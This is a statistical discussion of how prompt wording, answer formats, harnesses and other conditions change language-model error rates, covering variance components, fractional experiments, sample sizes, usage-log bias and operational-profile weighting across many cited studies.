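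Romanou and colleagues call the share of variance they attribute to altered prompts an upper bound, since it can include variation between runs. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) asked models from seven providers to score the text of 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and integrity. On average, differences between the texts accounted for 34.4% of the variance, and consistent differences between providers accounted for 33.4%. The other 32.2% combines the provider-by-text interaction with noise, which can't be separated because each model scored each text only once.

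That study used one fixed prompt per topic, so it has no prompt component. Any model-by-prompt effect is counted as part of the difference between providers, so a provider that looks lenient might be lenient only under the wording used.

Estimates of noise should also be interpreted carefully. Repeated runs accounted for 54% of the variance in the experiment on agents using scientific models, but only about 1% in *ReasonBENCH* (2025). The *ReasonBENCH* figure covers only shifts that affect a whole run. Changes in answers to single questions are included in the quarter of the variance that the paper leaves unexplained.

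### Small and large prompt components

The clearest evidence for small prompt effects comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Messing tested three models on 200 questions with four wordings of the instructions. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average score, while all the prompt terms together accounted for 2.7%. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the wordings, so the worst wording produced about 1.1 times as many errors as the best. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) similarly found more variation between subjects than between its 100 prompt variants.

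In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) found that prompts accounted for little of the variation in error on a much less clear-cut task. Sixteen models rated transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching, with three kinds of prompt. Hardy and Kim defined error as the squared difference between the standardised rating and a standardised estimate of how much the teacher's pupils had learned. The choice of prompt accounted for 2% of the variation in this error, and the pairing of model and prompt for another 2%.

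This supports the stronger form of separability, although the prompts had little average effect to carry over between models. The combination of model, prompt and transcript accounted for a larger share of the variance, 14%, so which prompt suited which model depended on the lesson. These differences mostly average out over many lessons, so they matter more for predicting a single rating than for predicting an average error. The estimate for the prompt alone is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 58%, because it is based on only three prompts.

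In other studies, the interaction between model and prompt accounts for more variance than the prompt alone. Messing had three language models judge whether other models' answers were safe, using five wordings of the judging instructions. Wording alone contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average, but the interaction between wording and judge contributed 12.4%. An analyst who saw only the first figure might have used just one wording and one judge.

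In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) used ten prompts to ask 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle. They ran each combination of model and prompt 100 times, so they can separate interaction from noise. Prompts explained 36.4% of the variance in the ideas' originality but only 4.2% of the variance in the number of ideas. The interaction between model and prompt explained 12.1% of the variance in originality and about 10.8% of the variance in the number of ideas, well over twice the prompts' own share for the number of ideas.

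### Two prompt conditions in the same study

Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, varied wording and answer format separately, so the results are relevant to both forms of the separability claim. Eleven open models rated eight symptoms of depression for each participant from 189 interviews, giving totals from 0 to 24. Lin crossed five wordings with three answer formats: digits, letters with A meaning "not at all", and letters with A meaning "nearly every day".

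| Source of variation in the total | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Model | 30.0% |
| Participant | 10.5% |
| Format | 5.9% |
| Model × format | 15.8% |
| Wording | 7.7% |
| Model × wording | 4.2% |
| Wording × format | 0.2% |
| Model × wording × format | 3.0% |

The effect of format on any one model is the average effect across models plus that model's own adjustment. Together, these two components account for 21.7% of the variance, and nearly three quarters of that is specific to the model. Measuring the effect of reversing the letters on one model would therefore tell an analyst little about the effect on another.

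Within a single model, format and wording combined much more simply. Their interaction, the sum of the last two rows, accounts for 3.2% of the score variance, compared with 21.7% for format and 11.9% for wording. Adding their separate effects would predict most of the variation across a model's 15 prompts. The weaker form of separability therefore fits these scores well, but the stronger form fits them badly for format.

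These effects are additive in symptom scores, not in error rates. A clinic would flag everyone who scores 10 or more, and Lin found that the share flagged follows an S-shaped curve as a model's average score rises. Raising the average by one point flags about 13 more people in 100 near the middle of the curve but far fewer near its ends. Two changes that each add a fixed number of points can therefore interact in their effect on how many people are wrongly flagged.

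### Why the shares differ

Messing reports shares of the variance of an average over many questions, while Lin and Haase et al. report shares of the variance of individual scores, so the denominators differ. Because the studies also use different prompts, tasks and models, comparing them cannot show which difference matters most, and comparisons within a study are more informative.

The choice of prompts alone can greatly change the share of score variance due to prompts. Messing's four MMLU wordings all kept the same task, answer format and way of reasoning. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off before they gave one. Including that wording, and counting the cut-off answers as wrong, would have raised the prompt share from 2.7% to 70% for the same models and questions. The larger figure would be right for an operator whose users might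 write such a prompt.

Other studies chose more varied prompts from the start. Lin's wordings include an instruction to rate any symptom the participant did not mention as absent, which changes the task as well as its phrasing. Hung went further and treated five different ways of eliciting a preference, such as forced choices and exchange rates, as the "prompts". Of the variance that distinguishes one model from another, 87.6% depended on the combination of model, method and outcome. Only 12.4% would survive a change of method. (This estimate covers five of Hung's eight models, since the other three gave too few usable answers.)

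The share of score variance due to prompt configuration also depends on the task. Anand graded 14 models, each with three prompt configurations, on several sets of questions with the same judges and scoring rules. Differences between configurations of the same model made up 55.7% of the variance between systems on MT-Bench and 26.1% on Arena-Hard. The estimate was zero, from a slightly smaller group of systems, on questions that Anand had selected because systems scored very differently on them. These figures combine the prompt's main effect with the model-by-prompt interaction, because Anand treated each configuration as belonging to one model.

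Prompts may explain little of the variance on MMLU because each question has a definite answer, whereas a rating leaves the model free to be lenient or strict. Boustanifar and Mansouri's results partly fit this explanation. Differences between texts explained 74% of the variance for sentiment but 13% for integrity, which is harder to define. However, a definite answer reduces disagreement only if the models can work it out. Texts explained only 4% of the variance for a measure with an explicit rule, the number of specific terms divided by the number of words, and the models' word counts ranged from a tenth of the true figure to more than twice it.

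The choice of models also affects these estimates. Lin tested only models of up to 21 billion parameters, and the larger ones varied less across prompts in how many people they flagged. The ceiling for MT-Bench rose from 0.60 to 0.80 when Anand dropped a weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate. When Boustanifar and Mansouri repeated part of their study with models from September 2026, the correlation between OpenAI's and Google's scores on the word-count measure rose from 0.37 to 0.61. Interaction shares measured on older or weaker models may therefore be too high for current ones.

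Small samples of models make the estimates unreliable. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) crossed five models with four benchmarks and four kinds of surrounding software. On a scale from 0 to 1, it estimated the consistency of differences between models across benchmarks and software at 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88.

### From a variance component to an error range

A variance component measures the spread of effects, not their direction or cause, so it gives no multiplier for a particular condition. Suppose one prompt in ten adds 30 points to the error rate and the other nine add nothing. The variance is 81 squared points. It is also 81 if half of all prompts add 18 points and the other half add nothing. An operator would want to find and ban the bad prompts in the first case, but could not tell from the variance component which case applied.

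The component also describes only the kind of conditions the researchers sampled. Noël says that the size of the framing component is a property of the design. A component estimated from rewordings does not measure the effects of distractors or faulty tools. A model-by-prompt component shows how two conditions combine within one model only if the study crossed them, as Lin did with wording and format.

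An analyst can use a variance component to estimate how uncertain a multiplier is when applied to a new model. Messing reanalysed results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, for 17 models under six harnesses. The published intervals, which reflected only repeated runs, separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. Once Messing allowed for differences between tasks and between harnesses, the intervals separated none. The model-by-harness component had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points.

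Suppose that switching harness adds 10 points to the error rate on average, and that a new model fails 20% of tasks with the old harness. Its predicted error rate with the new harness is then 30%, or 1.5 times the old rate. But each model has its own adjustment for each harness, so the effect of the switch varies between models with a standard deviation of 3.5 × √2, or about 5 points. If the adjustments follow a normal distribution, the 95% range for the new error rate is roughly 20% to 40%, or 1 to 2 times the old rate. Sampling error in the average effect and in the baseline would widen this range.

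## What it takes to estimate a condition multiplier

The number of combinations to test grows quickly as conditions are added. Four conditions with three levels each make 81 configurations per model, and ten conditions with two levels each make 1,024. If the ten multipliers are separable, a baseline and one multiplier per condition are enough to describe all 1,024 configurations with 11 numbers. Adding an interaction for each of the 45 pairs raises the total to 56.

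Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) faced this problem in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* with retrieval pipelines, which search a document collection and pass what they find to a language model. Eight design choices with two to five options each gave 30,720 configurations, and they estimated that testing them all would cost about $600,000 in model fees. They tested 167, and the whole study cost about $5,200. A statistical model with every pairwise interaction has 232 unknowns (a baseline, 22 effects of single options and 209 effects of pairs of options), so 167 configurations cannot determine them all.

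### Fractional experiments and aliasing

A fractional experiment runs a chosen part of the full set of configurations. For example, an experiment might have four conditions that are each on or off: unfamiliar format, long context, distractors and faulty tools. One standard half fraction consists of the baseline, the six pairs and all four conditions together. Distractors never occur alone, but we can still estimate their effect by comparing the four configurations that have them with the four that don't. Each of the other conditions is on in half of each group, so its own effect cancels out.

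The drawback is aliasing. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) shows that this design can estimate the two-way interactions only in three confounded pairs. Here, the interaction of length with distractors would be inseparable from that of format with tools. The effect of each single condition is also mixed with the three-way interaction of the other three conditions.

*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) uses this design for four aids to a coding agent. The half fraction can show that two aids may help only in combination, but it can't distinguish between two possible pairs.

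With five on/off conditions, a half fraction (16 of the 32 possible combinations) can separate all the single and pairwise effects. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) applies such a design to five choices in training small language models. Its 16 configurations have one, three or all five choices switched on. It estimates the ten pairwise interactions without running any configuration with exactly two choices on, which works only if interactions among three or more choices are negligible. The design also omits the configuration with every choice off, which an analyst would need as the baseline for multipliers.

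Chen (2026), in *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization*, states that a fractional design estimates the effect of interest plus or minus every effect aliased with it. Using one therefore requires assuming that the aliased effects are zero. Experimenters usually justify this by "effect hierarchy", the principle that interactions among many factors tend to be negligible. For error rates, whether the assumption holds also depends on the scale. Even if each condition multiplies the error rate by the same factor regardless of the other conditions, there will be interactions of every order when effects are measured in percentage points.

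### A half fraction that its authors decline to interpret

In *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?*, Anand, Wang and Du (2026) ran a half fraction on an agent task. The agent must complete eight operations, choosing one of several options for each. The right option depends on a number stored in a register, and completed operations change the stored numbers. A wrong choice ends the task.

The researchers varied four conditions and gave GPT-6 Luna two randomly generated tasks in each of eight configurations, for 16 runs. The model succeeded in half of the runs. The failure counts below follow from the differences in success rate the paper reports.

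| Change | Failures before | Failures after | Apparent error multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest chain of dependent operations, from 2 to 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 1.67 |
| Options per operation, from 2 to 8 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0.33 |
| Registers in use, from 1 to 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0.60 |
| Tool replies repeat the current register values | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0.33 |

The agent's failure rate was two thirds lower when it was offered more wrong options. Anand and colleagues do not conclude that the extra options caused the drop, because they tested only one model on two tasks per configuration, and because a three-way interaction could explain each effect.

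Other results in the same paper show that this concern is realistic. The researchers ran simple programs with known weaknesses through every combination of conditions. One program could store only two registers and check only four options. It nearly always failed with eight options per operation. With two options, it nearly always succeeded unless it had to track eight registers without reminders. It therefore succeeded in three of the eight combinations of options, registers and reminders, and chain length made almost no difference.

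A half fraction would test four of those combinations with long chains and the other four with short chains. One group would have two of the three successes and the other would have one, so chain length would appear to change the success rate by about 24 percentage points.

Testing only a fraction of the configurations mainly saves the work of building the rest. Chen shows that, for a fixed total number of runs, concentrating them in fewer configurations does not by itself make the estimated effects more precise. An experimenter with 1,600 runs can do 100 in each of 16 configurations or 200 in each of eight, and will estimate differences in failure rate with about the same precision. If a script can switch every condition on and off, testing the full set takes little more work and avoids aliasing.

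Chen finds that testing for the aliased effects, and assuming they are zero if none appears, can make 95% confidence intervals contain the true value less than 95% of the time.

### How many failures an estimate needs

When failures are rare, precision depends on the number of failures, not the number of runs. If there are f0 failures at baseline and f1 with the condition, in equal numbers of independent runs, the standard error of the logarithm of the multiplier is about

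√(1/f0 + 1/f1)

For a ratio of ratios in a two-by-two table, which measures how far two conditions are from separable, it is about

√(1/f00 + 1/f10 + 1/f01 + 1/f11)

When failures are common, each cell lowers the squared standard error by 1/n, where n is the number of runs in that cell. In the GPT-6 Luna experiment, the multiplier for extra options is 0.33, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 1.2 if the runs are treated as independent.

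To estimate a quantity to within a factor of two either way with 95% confidence, an analyst needs 1.96 standard errors of its natural logarithm to equal ln 2, so the squared standard error must be 0.125. With f failures in each of four cells, the squared standard error is 4/f, so f must be 32. The table applies the same calculation to other quantities, assuming a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in every configuration.

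| Quantity | Configurations | Failures in each | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of one configuration | 1 | 8 | 8,000 |
| One multiplier | 2 | 16 | 32,000 |
| Failure rate of a pair of conditions, predicted from two multipliers | 3 | 24 | 72,000 |
| Ratio of ratios for a pair | 4 | 32 | 128,000 |

Conditions that raise the failure rate need fewer runs. Measuring a combination directly takes a ninth of the runs needed to predict it from separate multipliers, so estimating multipliers saves runs only if the analyst reuses them for many combinations.

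The number of runs needed also depends on which configurations are tested. With four two-level conditions, predicting the failure rate under all four from tests of one change at a time would take about 520,000 runs, divided equally among five configurations. It takes this many because the prediction multiplies four measured rates and divides by the baseline rate three times, so any error in the baseline counts three times. Measuring all 16 configurations directly would take 128,000 runs. If the multipliers are separable, fitting them to runs spread evenly over the 16 configurations would take only about 40,000, because every run helps to estimate every multiplier. Testing combinations is therefore better even when an analyst is confident that the multipliers are separable, and the same data can be used to check whether they are.

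At one dollar per run, estimating a single ratio of ratios for one model would cost $128,000. Agent tasks can cost far more, and Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) note in *HiBayES* that solving one task in some benchmarks can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. Testing more conditions need not raise the cost in proportion. If higher-order interactions are negligible, the same 128,000 runs, spread over 1,024 configurations at 125 runs each, would estimate all 45 pairwise interactions among ten conditions to within a factor of two. About two of the 45 would still look significant at the 95% level by chance.

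### Cells with no failures, and paired tasks

A baseline with no failures gives no multiplier. Zero failures in n runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3/n, so seeing no failures in 1,000 runs does not rule out a rate of 0.3%. Anand and colleagues give an example with rare successes, in which a program with a true success rate of 1 in 70 failed all 256 tasks in a sample. This had a 2.5% chance of happening.

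A model that fails every task is just as uninformative. In a full factorial experiment by the same researchers, a small Qwen model failed all 256 tasks, so every condition had an apparent multiplier of 1.

Estimating a multiplier takes fewer runs on harder tasks because failures are more common. If about 20% of runs fail, it takes roughly 64 runs per configuration, compared with 16,000 at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. But the analyst then has to assume that the multiplier also holds on easy tasks, where the baseline failure rate is lower.

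Running the same tasks under both conditions can also reduce the cost. The squared standard error of the log multiplier is then

(number of tasks whose outcome changes) / (f0 · f1)

Suppose 16 tasks fail at baseline and 32 fail with distractors. If the two conditions use different tasks, the standard error is 0.31. If they use the same tasks and 12 fail both times, 24 tasks change outcome and the standard error falls to 0.22, about the same reduction as doubling the number of runs would give.

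The gain from pairing depends on the same tasks failing repeatedly. Luettgau and colleagues found this pattern on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. On most tasks, models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. If failures occur at random once in 1,000 runs, almost no task fails twice and pairing helps little. Repeated runs of the same few tasks cannot replace new tasks, because they provide little information about how the multiplier varies between tasks.

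### Why usage logs do not solve the problem

A deployed system may handle a million requests in a month, far more than any experiment. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025), a survey for military testers, distinguishes designed experiments from "free play", in which testers record whatever conditions occur. Usage logs are free play on a large scale, and they have several weaknesses as a source of multipliers.

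Conditions tend to occur together, as they do late in an agent's session. Suppose that, out of a million requests, 498,000 have a short context and few tools, 498,000 have a long context and many tools, and 2,000 have each of the two mixed combinations. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, each mixed combination has only two failures, so the ratio of ratios is uncertain by a factor of about seven either way. An experiment with 16,000 runs split evenly among the four combinations would be just as precise.

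More data won't correct the bias that arises when users choose the conditions. Suppose a search tool halves the failure rate on every task, from 2% to 1% on easy tasks and from 40% to 20% on hard ones. Users turn it on mostly when a task looks hard, so 70% of requests with the tool are hard, compared with 10% of those without it. In the log, the failure rate is 14.3% with the tool and 5.8% without it. The apparent multiplier is therefore about 2.5, although the true one is 0.5. Adjusting for difficulty would help only if the log recorded difficulty well.

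Many failures also go unrecorded, because nobody checks most answers. If users notice mistakes more easily in short answers than in long ones, complaints will make long answers look safer than they are.

An operator can avoid the selection problem by assigning some conditions at random, for instance by randomizing the prompt format or the number of retrieved passages in a small share of requests. The operator can't randomize conditions that users determine, such as the length of the contract they upload.

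### Hierarchical models

When there are too few data to estimate every interaction separately, a hierarchical model estimates them together and pulls each one towards a common value. For interactions between conditions, the natural value is zero on the chosen scale. If L is the measured logarithm of a ratio of ratios, s its standard error and τ the typical size of interactions, the simplest version gives the estimate

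L · τ² / (τ² + s²)

If the measured ratio of ratios is 2 and s = 0.5, the estimate is 1.10 when τ is 0.2 and 1.41 when τ is 0.5. An analyst with 45 pairs of conditions can estimate τ from the spread of the measured interactions, but an analyst with only one pair must assume a value.

The method assumes that interactions are mostly small and come from one distribution. This is a poor assumption when one condition affects errors only when another is present. The model will shrink such an interaction along with the noise unless there is plenty of data on that pair.

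Government institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute with its HiBayES software, have begun to promote statistical models of this kind. In one example, Luettgau and colleagues analysed 11,650 runs of four language models on GAIA and let the effect of reasoning effort vary with the model and the difficulty of the task. The software can fit a statistical model with and without an interaction, then compare how well each version should predict new data. The analysis uses log odds, so its multipliers apply to the odds of success, not the error rate.

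One of their rules would be risky for testing separability. They treat two models as equivalent if one's 95% interval lies inside the other's, but a very small experiment gives an interval wide enough to contain almost any other. To support separability, the interval for the ratio of ratios should lie inside limits the analyst set beforehand, such as 0.5 to 2.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, takes a similar approach, applying regression models with random effects to AI benchmarks. NIST's summary, *New Report*, describes results for 22 AI models on three benchmarks. The regression models rely on more assumptions than simple averages do, but they often give narrower intervals and provide some ways to check those assumptions. The analysis separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions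 from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A multiplier used in deployment has to apply to the wider population, which makes its interval wider.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) treats prompt templates as draws from a shared distribution, so a few runs can show how much performance varies between templates, but not the multiplier for any one template.

### Testing multipliers on held-out combinations

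An analyst can test multipliers by estimating them from some combinations of conditions and using them to predict error rates for the others. This checks whether the multipliers combine within one model. To check whether they carry over between models, the analyst should hold out whole models.

Anand and colleagues restricted the memory and search of each of their programs, first separately and then together, which allows a simple test of this kind. The rates below are averages over one family of tasks.

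| Program | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 0% |
| Remembers two registers | 24.4% |
| Checks four options | 32.6% |
| Both restrictions, measured | 48.9% |
| Both, predicted by adding failure rates | 57.0% |
| Both, predicted by multiplying success rates | 49.0% |

Multiplying success rates predicts the combined result almost exactly, but error multipliers cannot predict it because the baseline error rate is zero. The result fits the pattern for separate causes of failure, since either restriction alone can end a task and the researchers balanced the tasks so that the two kinds of difficulty occur independently. In real systems, the two may not be independent.

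Levy and colleagues provide a harder test on real retrieval pipelines. They scored each pipeline from 0 to 1 on how well it ranked relevant documents, and the baseline scored 0.412. The three techniques with the largest separate gains should together have raised the score by 46.6%, to 0.604, but the pipeline that combined them gained only 17.2%, to 0.483.

Treating each technique's effect as a multiplier on the shortfall from a perfect score does not help, because it predicts a score between 0.58 and 0.60, depending on how the total gain divides among the three techniques. Levy and colleagues suggest that the techniques' effects partly overlap. Their combined pipeline also differed from the baseline in other ways, which may explain some of the missing gain. But across 17 combinations, the actual gain fell short of the prediction by 7% to 72%, with a median of 41%.

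The separate gains predicted a 28% improvement in faithfulness, the degree to which the retrieved documents support the answer, and the best full pipeline achieved 32%. Selecting the best of many pipelines tends to inflate its score, which weakens this evidence.

### How much error a risk estimate can tolerate

The tolerable error depends on the decision. If an operator accepts failure rates up to 1% and the multipliers predict 0.2%, the decision changes only if the true rate is more than five times the prediction. If they predict 0.8%, it changes if the true rate is more than 25% above the prediction. Predictions that are too low matter more for safety, so test results should include the worst underprediction as well as the average error.

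Where no particular decision sets the limit, a factor of two is a reasonable default for rare failures. A stricter standard soon requires much more data, because halving the uncertainty on the log scale takes four times as many failures. For common failures, a factor of two is too lenient, because a prediction of 50% would pass for any true rate of 25% or more.

The multipliers should therefore also be more accurate than a simpler prediction. In the retrieval test, the multipliers predicted 0.604 and the measured value was 0.483. Assuming that the three techniques had no effect would have given 0.412, which is closer. The baseline rate was also more accurate than the multipliers for GPT-4o-mini with three added instructions, as was the rate with compiler feedback alone in the Lean experiment.

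A successful test supports the multipliers only for the model version, task mix and range of conditions it covered. An effect can reverse outside that range. In experiments by Levy and colleagues, a simple pipeline ranked documents better than a more elaborate one in collections of 5,000 and 15,000 documents. The elaborate pipeline did better from 25,000 documents upwards, and at 200,000 its score was 13.7% higher. A multiplier for the choice of pipeline, measured on a small collection, would have wrongly favored the simple pipeline for a large one.

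### Measuring the configurations in use

An operator can also skip the multipliers and measure the configurations that users actually encounter. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adapts this idea from software engineering. Its method, HIP-LLM, weights failure rates by an operational profile, the probability of each kind of input in actual use. The paper's profile covers types of task, such as programming in Python or C++, but an operator can weight configurations the same way.

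| Configuration | Share of use | Failure rate | Failures per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short context, few tools | 70% | 1% | 0.7 |
| Long context, few tools | 25% | 4% | 1.0 |
| Long context, many tools, distractors | 5% | 20% | 1.0 |
| All use | 100% | 2.7% | 2.7 |

Collecting about eight failures in each configuration would take roughly 1,000 runs, and the calculation requires no assumption about how the conditions combine. If the last configuration's share of use grew to 20% and the first's fell by the same amount, the operator could recalculate the overall rate as about 5.6% without new tests. But this method cannot estimate the rate for an unmeasured configuration, and the operator would still need new measurements after a model update.

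HIP-LLM also estimates the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without failure. At a failure rate of 2.7%, that chance is about 6.5% for 100 independent tasks. Since the true rate is uncertain, the method averages over plausible rates. It uses a range of prior beliefs instead of a single one, and shows how much the estimate depends on the prior.

These calculations assume that every task starts in a fresh session and that outcomes are independent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that long-context and agentic workflows violate this assumption, because earlier steps affect later ones through memory or tool use. Length, distractors and tools matter most in these same workflows. An operator can partly avoid the problem by counting a whole session as one trial, but this leaves far fewer trials.

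Some configurations will be too rare or too new to measure well, and multipliers can still supply a starting guess for them. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) predicts a system's success rate on a new benchmark from public results and a few observed outcomes, and gives the public results the weight of two observations. The same formula can combine a failure rate m, predicted from multipliers, with s failures in n runs:

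estimated failure rate = (2m + s) / (2 + n)

If the multipliers predict a 20% failure rate and five of the first ten runs fail, the estimate rises to 45%. For rare failures, the prediction would need far more weight. Otherwise, with a predicted rate of 0.1%, a single failure in ten runs would raise the estimate to 8%.
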